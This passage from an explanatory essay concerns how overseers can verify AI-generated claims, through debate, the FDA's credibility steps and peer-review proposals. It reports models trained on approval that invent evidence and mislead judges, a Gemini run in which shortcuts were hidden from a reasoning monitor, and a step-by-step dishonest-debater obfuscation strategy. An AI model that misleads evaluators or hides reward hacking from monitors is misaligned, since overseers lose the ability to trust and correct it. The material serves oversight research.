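| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval did not reflect better answers. The judges' approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. In the first row, even if the judges had approved every correct answer, their approval would have multiplied the odds of correctness by only 2.4 before training (1/0.41) and 1.5 afterward (1/0.651).

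The question-answering model also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on running their own tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but judges could easily find its error.

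The programming result depends on a substitute for human ratings, because the researchers had too few real ones. They noticed that judges usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests available. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled judges far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the original reward caused the problem.

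The models were small even for 2024, and the judges had only minutes, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models or about an expert given a week. But the cause of the effect applies more widely, since a stronger model can also learn what its judges miss. Developers may not notice this, because they too judge a model partly by reading its answers. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

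### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Overseers can also check the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or a monitoring program can search it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task. This works only as long as training does not teach the model to leave such plans out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. A penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The figures here come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so an overseer who looked only for those terms would have concluded that the model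 was cheating much less. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in signs. The shortcuts it did not mention would have increased from 11 to 46, while those a monitor could read about would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty would have hidden many shortcuts without reducing the total.

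In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although the affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Two AI systems and one judge

A judge who cannot find an error alone may recognize it if someone else has a reason to point it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

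The judge does not have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system, the author, submits a large change to a program, and another, the critic, objects that a particular function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a library of shared code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company uses a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the company uses.

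*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. The debaters argued for three rounds, and a program marked every quotation that matched the story, so the judges knew which quotations were real. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

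| Help available to the judge | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Human judges with two debaters were almost as accurate as people who could read the story, and those readers were right at least 89% of the time. The judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. An overseer could accept confident verdicts like these and investigate the rest.

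Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. With a single adviser, this made AI judges less accurate, much as training on approval had done in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. With two debaters, it made the judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped models more when they defended the right answer.

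A patent examiner normally hears only from the applicant, but a court considering a challenge to a patent, as in the galantamine case, also hears from a competitor with a reason to look for flaws.

The experiment made debate easier than it would be in a laboratory or a drug agency. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they had read the story, whereas an overseer may have all the data and still lack the skill to interpret it. The debaters also had marked quotations, without which a debater could have invented a different story to support the wrong answer. The scientific equivalent would be data that both sides trust, but even that may not be enough, because two debaters could quote aducanumab's trial results accurately and still disagree about whether the dose explained them.

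Khan and colleagues also used models that earlier training had made somewhat honest, so their results may not apply to a model that tries to deceive. The best debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which is much weaker than current models. This may have limited the results, since human judges most often made mistakes because the debater defending the truth argued poorly.

### A flaw that neither side can find

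Debate helps if the honest side can show the judge where the other side went wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe 2020 experiments in which people debated physics questions, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both sides knew was wrong, even though neither could find the error. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

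The dishonest debater proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Take the false answer that you have to defend.
2. Choose a smaller claim that would support it and that an honest debater might make. The claim should have about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is false.
3. Argue that the smaller claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
4. Defend the smaller claim in the same way, and keep going.

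After enough repetitions, the argument contains false claims strong enough to support the answer, but neither the dishonest debater nor the honest one knows which claims are false. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Suppose such an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps to be true, and exactly one is false. The judge has time to check 20. If the honest debater could point to the false step, one check would be enough. Since he cannot, the judge picks 20 steps at random and has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. The other 98% of the time, every step she checks is correct, as it would be in a sound argument. If she initially thought the argument had a 50% chance of being sound, finding no errors raises that to only 50.5%.

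The debaters' statements do not help the judge, because a dishonest critic of a sound argument can make the same claim as an honest critic of a flawed one, that there is a flaw somewhere but he cannot find it. To have a 95% chance of finding the single false step among 1,000, she would have to check 950 steps, and the debate would have saved her almost no work.

She is much better off if the argument can survive a few mistakes. If it would fail only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps were false, 20 random checks would find a false step in a failed argument at least 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

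Factoring is a simple example. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can pick a point in the range of possible factors and claim that no factor lies below it and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but may have to factor the number to say which. No publicly known method can factor a large enough number in a reasonable time.

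A judge could learn to distrust this trick, because one side's proof is much easier to check than the other's. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because honest arguments about the same questions were also long, and a mistake in any of their many steps could ruin them.

Even honest experts can struggle to justify their conclusions to laypeople. An experienced engineer may be right to be 90% sure that a bridge design will fail, partly because of designs she has seen before. To persuade a layperson, she may need a much longer argument that avoids specialist concepts, and she might not be able to find a mistake in that argument herself. Goldman's point about esoteric premises applies even when the expert wants to explain everything.

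### Making the claimant find the error

Prover-estimator debate, described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, tries to solve the problem by changing who has to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then disputes one of those probabilities, saying whether it is too high or too low. They break up the disputed claim in the same way until a person can judge what remains. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the error and loses points if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

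Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into ten parts, of which one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. In a version with only one round, the prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the part is true, and she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points. One time out of ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

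0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The estimator can maintain that the whole claim is false because he has said that one of its ten parts is false and doesn't have to identify which. If all ten parts were true and the prover knew it, she would gain 0.1 points whichever part she picked. Under these rules, a claim fails if neither side knows where a flaw is. This shifts the burden to the claimant, as ab initio plausibility does in patent law.

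Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under certain conditions, and that an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. To win, the honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

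Their example of a stable argument concerns a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance. By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make it certain that the conclusion does not follow.

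Long mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense because one false step can invalidate them, so a proof assistant suits them better than prover-estimator debate. Debate of this kind should suit empirical claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but it is a poor fit for claims that depend on a long causal chain, such as the one from a gene editor to a child's recovery.

A true claim will lose if no stable argument supports it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the rules cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. The owner of the dapagliflozin patent lost in a similar way, because the patent application did not support the claim that the drug would work, even though it did.

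The protocol also has practical limits. The proof allows the estimator an amount of computing power that rises steeply with the number of parts per round. Going from five parts to ten multiplies one factor in that amount by about 33,000, so the prover has to break up claims a few parts at a time. The rules also treat the final human verdict as correct, although Wen and colleagues showed how unreliable a hurried verdict can be. The theorem guarantees only how well the players could do, so developers would still have to train models that play that well. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the coauthors found and fixed.

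### How AI systems differ from other applicants

People also tailor their writing to their judges. Patent attorneys learn from each refusal which wording examiners accept. Applicants can also learn to leave things out, as Google's model did. If a company is refused a patent because it admitted a weakness, it may not mention the weakness in its next application.

AI systems differ most from attorneys and drug companies in scale. An attorney sees a limited number of decisions each year, but a training run can draw on many thousands of ratings, and every copy of the resulting model shares what it learned. Each additional claim also costs almost nothing to produce, so the expense that deters some companies from submitting useless drugs does little to deter an AI system.

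A researcher who invents trial data can lose her career or face prosecution, but a model cannot. Courts can hold the model's developer responsible, which gives the developer a reason to catch false claims. But the threat of liability is most effective against someone who knows the truth, and the developer may have been convinced by the same false argument as everyone else.

Reputation gives a person or company a reason to be careful over many years. Developers have reputations to protect, but they often replace a model within months. The new model may have learned different behavior in training, so the old model's record is only a rough guide to how far to trust the new one.

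In other respects an overseer has more power over an AI system than a patent examiner has over an applicant, because an AI system can be tested in two ways that an applicant cannot. Under the debate rules that Barnes and Christiano developed, a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. If it contradicts the opponent, the judge can see the inconsistency. An overseer can also give a model thousands of questions with known answers and measure how often it argues convincingly for the wrong one.

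## Deciding how far to rely on an AI-generated claim

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a draft procedure for deciding how far to trust AI models that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The more a decision depends on the model, and the more harm a wrong decision could do, the more evidence the agency wants that the model is credible.

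Suppose a drug company receives an AI-generated claim that an approved arthritis drug will slow a rare disease that scars the kidneys. About 3,000 people have the disease. According to the AI system, the drug blocks a protein that drives the scarring, and it cut the yearly loss of kidney function by 40% in simulations of 10,000 patients. The system built the simulations itself, and they are too complicated for the company or any outside overseer to check. No patient with the disease has taken the drug.

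### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA asks a company to:

1. define the question that the model will help answer
2. define the model's role and say what other evidence the company will use
3. assess the risk of relying on the model
4. plan how to show that its output is credible
5. carry out the plan
6. report the results and any departures from the plan
7. decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

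The risk in step 3 depends on two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome could be if the answer is wrong.

The agency illustrates the ratings with two hypothetical drugs. One can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying in the hospital for 24 hours. The other is injectable, and an AI system checks how full each vial is, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. The table adds two uses of the kidney simulations, rated by the same method.

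| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone who goes home | High | High | High |
| Checks vials that staff also sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Kidney simulations as the only evidence (invented) | High | High | High |
| Kidney simulations supporting a trial in patients (invented) | Low | High | Medium |

The consequence stays high in the last row because the FDA wants companies to rate it without considering how they use the model. A patient who takes a useless drug is equally badly off whether a simulation or a trial misled her doctor.

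The plan in step 4 depends on the risk. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for very little. For a high-risk model, it may ask how the model works, where its training data came from, how developers trained it, how accurate it is and what its limitations are. It wants companies to test models on data not used to develop them. If a person will work with the model, the company should test how well the two perform together.

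The kidney simulations would probably fail at this step. The company could hold back some patients' records and check whether the simulations predict how their disease progressed. But none of those patients took the arthritis drug, so the records cannot show whether the simulations predict its effect.

If a model falls short at step 7, the company can add other kinds of evidence to rely less on the model. It can also test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modeling approach or stop using the model for that purpose. For the kidney drug, adding evidence is the most promising option, because an overseer who cannot follow the simulations can still judge an experiment on kidney tissue.

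The procedure has no numerical thresholds. Both of the FDA's examples concern the harm from trusting a model that is wrong, but ignoring a model that is right can also do harm, especially when patients have no other treatment. The draft also excludes drug discovery, so the company could let the AI choose which drug to study without following any of these steps. They would apply only once the company offered the simulations as evidence.

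The guidance is nonbinding, and in June 2026 the FDA still labeled it a draft and "not for implementation." The agency does not appear to have finalized it since. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, the drug center's contact for the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads AI work across the agency.

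The FDA takes a similar approach in its August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, supports these two measures but wants the FDA to refine them.

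### An AI tool that reads liver biopsies

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has accepted an AI tool for use in drug trials. The tool, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Trials use biopsy scores to decide who can enroll and whether a drug has worked, but pathologists often disagree about them.

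PathAI trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease trials* (2025). EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports that PathAI tested the tool on two sets of biopsies it had not used for training, with pass marks set in advance. PathAI then locked the model so that it could not change, and began further tests.

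In most of those tests, two pathologists scored each biopsy and a third settled disagreements. PathAI treated this panel's scores as the truth and measured how closely the tool and individual pathologists matched them. The measure was a version of kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two readers agree on 70% of biopsies and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. PathAI used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses.

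In the final test, which used the tool as a trial would, the tool did at least as well as individual pathologists on fat and scarring. It did better than they did on inflammation and on ballooning, a kind of swelling in damaged liver cells. Pathologists disagree most on these two features.

The EMA's acceptance of AIM-NASH is narrow. A pathologist must review the tool's output and accept or reject each score. Trials should use one particular model of slide scanner, and PathAI may have to apply again if it makes major changes to the tool. The FDA (2025) also accepted AIM-NASH that December, making it the first AI tool the agency had accepted for drug development.

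The tests show that the tool scores biopsies much as a panel of experts would, but not that the scores predict which patients will develop liver failure. The tool may also repeat the panel's mistakes. The pathologist's review is a weaker safeguard if she is busy and gets used to accepting every score.

The EMA could rely on these tests because the tool performs the same task repeatedly, and people can perform it too. The kidney claim is a single prediction that nobody can compare with an expert's answer. The nearest equivalent would be to test the AI system on other drugs and diseases, using trials that ended after its training so that it could not have seen the results. A good record would be a reason to take the kidney claim seriously, but would not verify it.

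### The kidney drug at the patent office, the FDA and a journal

The company could apply for a patent on using the drug against the kidney disease. Because the drug is not new, the European Patent Office would want proof of the effect in the application. If scientists already knew that the protein drives the scarring and that the drug blocks the protein, reasoning from those facts might be enough for the Office and for a British court. The application would probably fail if the only evidence of the protein's role came from the simulations.

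An American examiner would presume the claim was true unless she had reason to doubt it, so she might well grant the patent. A court could later strike it down as an untested hypothesis, as happened with the galantamine patent. The company would also have to name a human inventor, which could be difficult if the AI system had the idea.

The FDA would not approve the new use on simulations alone, because they are not well-controlled studies. It might grant accelerated approval, but only if a trial in patients showed that the drug reduced protein in the urine, a common sign of kidney damage, and the agency thought the reduction reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The plausible mechanism framework would be a poor fit, because a randomized trial is probably feasible with 3,000 patients.

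Publishing the claim in a journal would require the least evidence. Reviewers might have an AI system rerun the code, which would show that the simulations produce the reported 40% but not that real kidneys behave the same way.

The company could therefore end up with an American patent and a published paper on a treatment that nobody had tested. Doctors can already prescribe the drug, because it is sold for arthritis and the law lets them use it for other diseases. An FDA refusal would not stop a doctor who took the patent and the paper as evidence that the drug works.

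### Proposals for coping with cheap claims

AI systems can also produce thousands of such claims. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that scientists now have more trouble testing ideas than generating them, because laboratory work, clinical trials and peer review cannot expand as fast as AI output.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a simple model of the problem. They define verification pressure as

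Λ = R × C / B,

where R is the number of claims arriving in a given period, C is the cost of getting decisive evidence about one claim, and B is how much checking reviewers can do in that period. If Λ is 1 or less, they can check everything. If it is 5, they can check a fifth of the claims and must judge the rest by appearances, such as polished writing or a good benchmark score.

The effective cost C of a test is its price divided by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a drug can be tested in a kidney simulation that costs $100 but rates only 0.001, because nobody knows whether the simulation resembles a real kidney. Its effective cost is $100,000. A tissue experiment that costs $50,000 and rates 0.8 has an effective cost of $62,500, so it is the cheaper way to find out whether the drug works.

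You and colleagues then calculate how closely reviewers' scores follow the true quality of the work. If q is the share of claims that reviewers check, and r is the variance of the errors in their quick judgments divided by the variance in true quality, the correlation is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r).

If reviewers check everything, the correlation is 1. If they check a fifth, it falls to 0.78 when r is 1 and to 0.53 when r is 4. The model's assumption that a full check always reveals the truth is optimistic.

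You et al. conclude that AI reviewers should test claims instead of imitating human reviews. These reviewers should run the code, repeat the analysis with different random numbers and look for conditions under which the result disappears. An AI reviewer could do this with the kidney simulations. If the 40% benefit vanished after a small change to one uncertain assumption, the company would have good reason to doubt the result without having to understand the whole model.

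They also propose reviewing papers in stages. Authors would name one main claim and say how to verify it. Only papers whose claims came with data, code or proofs would go on to a full review.

*The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, instead proposes giving each claim a status that reflects how deeply someone has checked it, with explicit conditions for changing that status. Prediction markets, statistical thresholds and searches for anomalies would help decide which claims to check first. For the kidney drug, suitable labels might be "proposed," "simulation reproduced," "confirmed in tissue" and "confirmed in patients." A doctor could then see how little support the claim had, which she could not learn from its publication alone.

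The paper supports its case with a 21% success rate for AI at detecting errors in manuscripts. That figure is probably out of date, because every system in Litvak's more recent test did better on planted errors. However, finding errors in a manuscript is much easier than finding out whether a drug protects kidneys.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that authors should do more of the work of making claims easy to check. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough time and skill to keep out some bad work. AI has removed most of that effort without making papers much easier to check. Ma notes that a leading preprint server now requires computer science survey articles to pass peer review before they are posted, because AI has made them so quick to write.

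Ma's solution is a "blueprint," a diagram that accompanies a paper and links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Software can flag claims that the author marks as supported without attaching evidence, and reviewers can attach objections to particular claims. A blueprint for the kidney drug would include at least four claims: the protein drives the scarring, the drug blocks the protein, enough of the drug reaches the kidney, and less scarring preserves kidney function. A kidney specialist could check one claim without following the rest, and might notice that only the simulations show enough of the drug reaching the kidney.

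The author prepares the blueprint once, which is meant to save every later reader time, though Ma acknowledges that this is still untested. The proposal also does little to discourage bad claims, since an AI system can write a blueprint almost as easily as a paper.

Making claimants pay for an experiment would discourage them more. Ma does not propose this, but it follows from Bates and colleagues' rule that a false claim should not be profitable on average. If the company had to pay for a $50,000 tissue test that 5% of useless drugs pass, the reward for passing could be at most $1 million. University laboratories with little money would struggle to pay such a fee, so a funder might have to pay it for them.

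### Refutability and gaming

In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argues that many reports of AI discoveries are not scientific claims, because nobody could show them to be wrong. A discovery may already have been in the model's training data, perhaps in another language. Developers keep updating their models, so others cannot repeat the work. Researchers seldom report failed attempts or publish their full conversations with the model, which would show how much they contributed themselves. Mossel wants the model, its training data and method, and the conversations to be public.

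He questions the claim that AI systems can reason and discover, not each scientific result they produce. In principle, a trial that gives some patients the drug and others a placebo could easily refute the kidney claim. An overseer who can run that trial does not need the training data to check the claim.

Mossel's objection matters more if she is relying on the system's record. She would then need to know how many other suggestions it has made, whether they failed, and whether the company has since changed the model. The training data could also matter to the patent, because the use might not be new if the idea came from an obscure public document.

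People can also game any published sign of quality. You and colleagues cite an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, in which an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist of good practices. Authors could satisfy it by inventing justifications. Ma concedes that people could invent blueprints too. Graded labels would probably have the same problem. If "confirmed in tissue" attracted investors, companies would look for drugs that pass the tissue test, whether or not those drugs help patients.

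You et al. suggest thoroughly checking a random sample of accepted papers, and argue that even a low chance of such an audit would deter weak claims. Whether it would depends on the penalty. Suppose a false claim is worth $1 million if it goes undetected, and an audit would certainly expose it. If the chance of an audit is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $19 million to make the claim unprofitable. But You et al. want audits to correct the record, not to punish authors. For an AI-generated claim, any penalty would have to fall on the company that submitted it.

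### An assay, a trial or a prescription

How much support the kidney claim needs depends on what someone will do after accepting it. Neither the FDA nor any of these researchers sets numerical thresholds for such decisions. The following calculation applies the threshold formula to the kidney example. It is an inference, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose tests on other drugs show that 2% of the drugs the system suggests work. For $50,000, the company can run a laboratory test on kidney tissue that passes 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. Of 1,000 suggested drugs, 20 would work, and 16 of those would pass, along with 49 of the 980 that don't work. A drug that passes therefore has about a 25% chance of working.

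A trial of a useless drug would waste $10 million, and refusing to test one that works would lose benefits worth $40 million on average. The threshold for funding a trial is therefore 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If the trial passes 80% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't, a drug that passes both the assay and the trial has a 91% chance of working. The drug also raises the risk of serious infections, so doctors judge that giving patients a useless drug would do three times as much harm as withholding a useful one. Their threshold for prescribing it is therefore 75%.

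| Decision | Evidence available | Chance the claim is true | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the assay | Simulations and the system's record | 2% | 1.7% | Yes, narrowly |
| Fund a trial | Simulations and the system's record | 2% | 20% | No |
| Fund a trial | Assay added | 25% | 20% | Yes |
| Treat patients routinely | Assay added | 25% | 75% | No |
| Treat patients routinely | Assay and trial added | 91% | 75% | Yes |

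The assay's threshold is 1.7%, well above the roughly 0.1% that comes from comparing its $50,000 price with the $40 million at stake. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing and leading to a wasted $10 million trial, which adds $500,000 to the average cost of testing it. A drug that works has a 20% chance of failing the assay, which reduces the average benefit of testing it to about $32 million. The threshold is therefore $0.55 million divided by $32.5 million.

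The answer could differ for a single patient who is about to lose her kidneys and has no other treatment. If taking a useless drug would harm her only a quarter as much as missing a useful one, the threshold drops to 20%. She and her doctor could reasonably try the drug after a successful assay, as long as they watched for infections and recorded what happened.

These answers can change quickly if the AI system produces more claims or learns to pass the test. If it makes ten times as many suggestions and all the extra ones are wrong, only 0.2% are correct, and a drug that passes the assay has a 3% chance of working, which is too low to justify a trial. If the number of suggestions stays the same but developers train the system on assay results, it may learn to pick drugs that pass without helping patients. If 20% of useless drugs then pass, the chance that a passing drug works falls from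 25% to about 8%, and the company should not fund the trial. The company could protect itself by running a second kind of tissue test and never training the system on the results.
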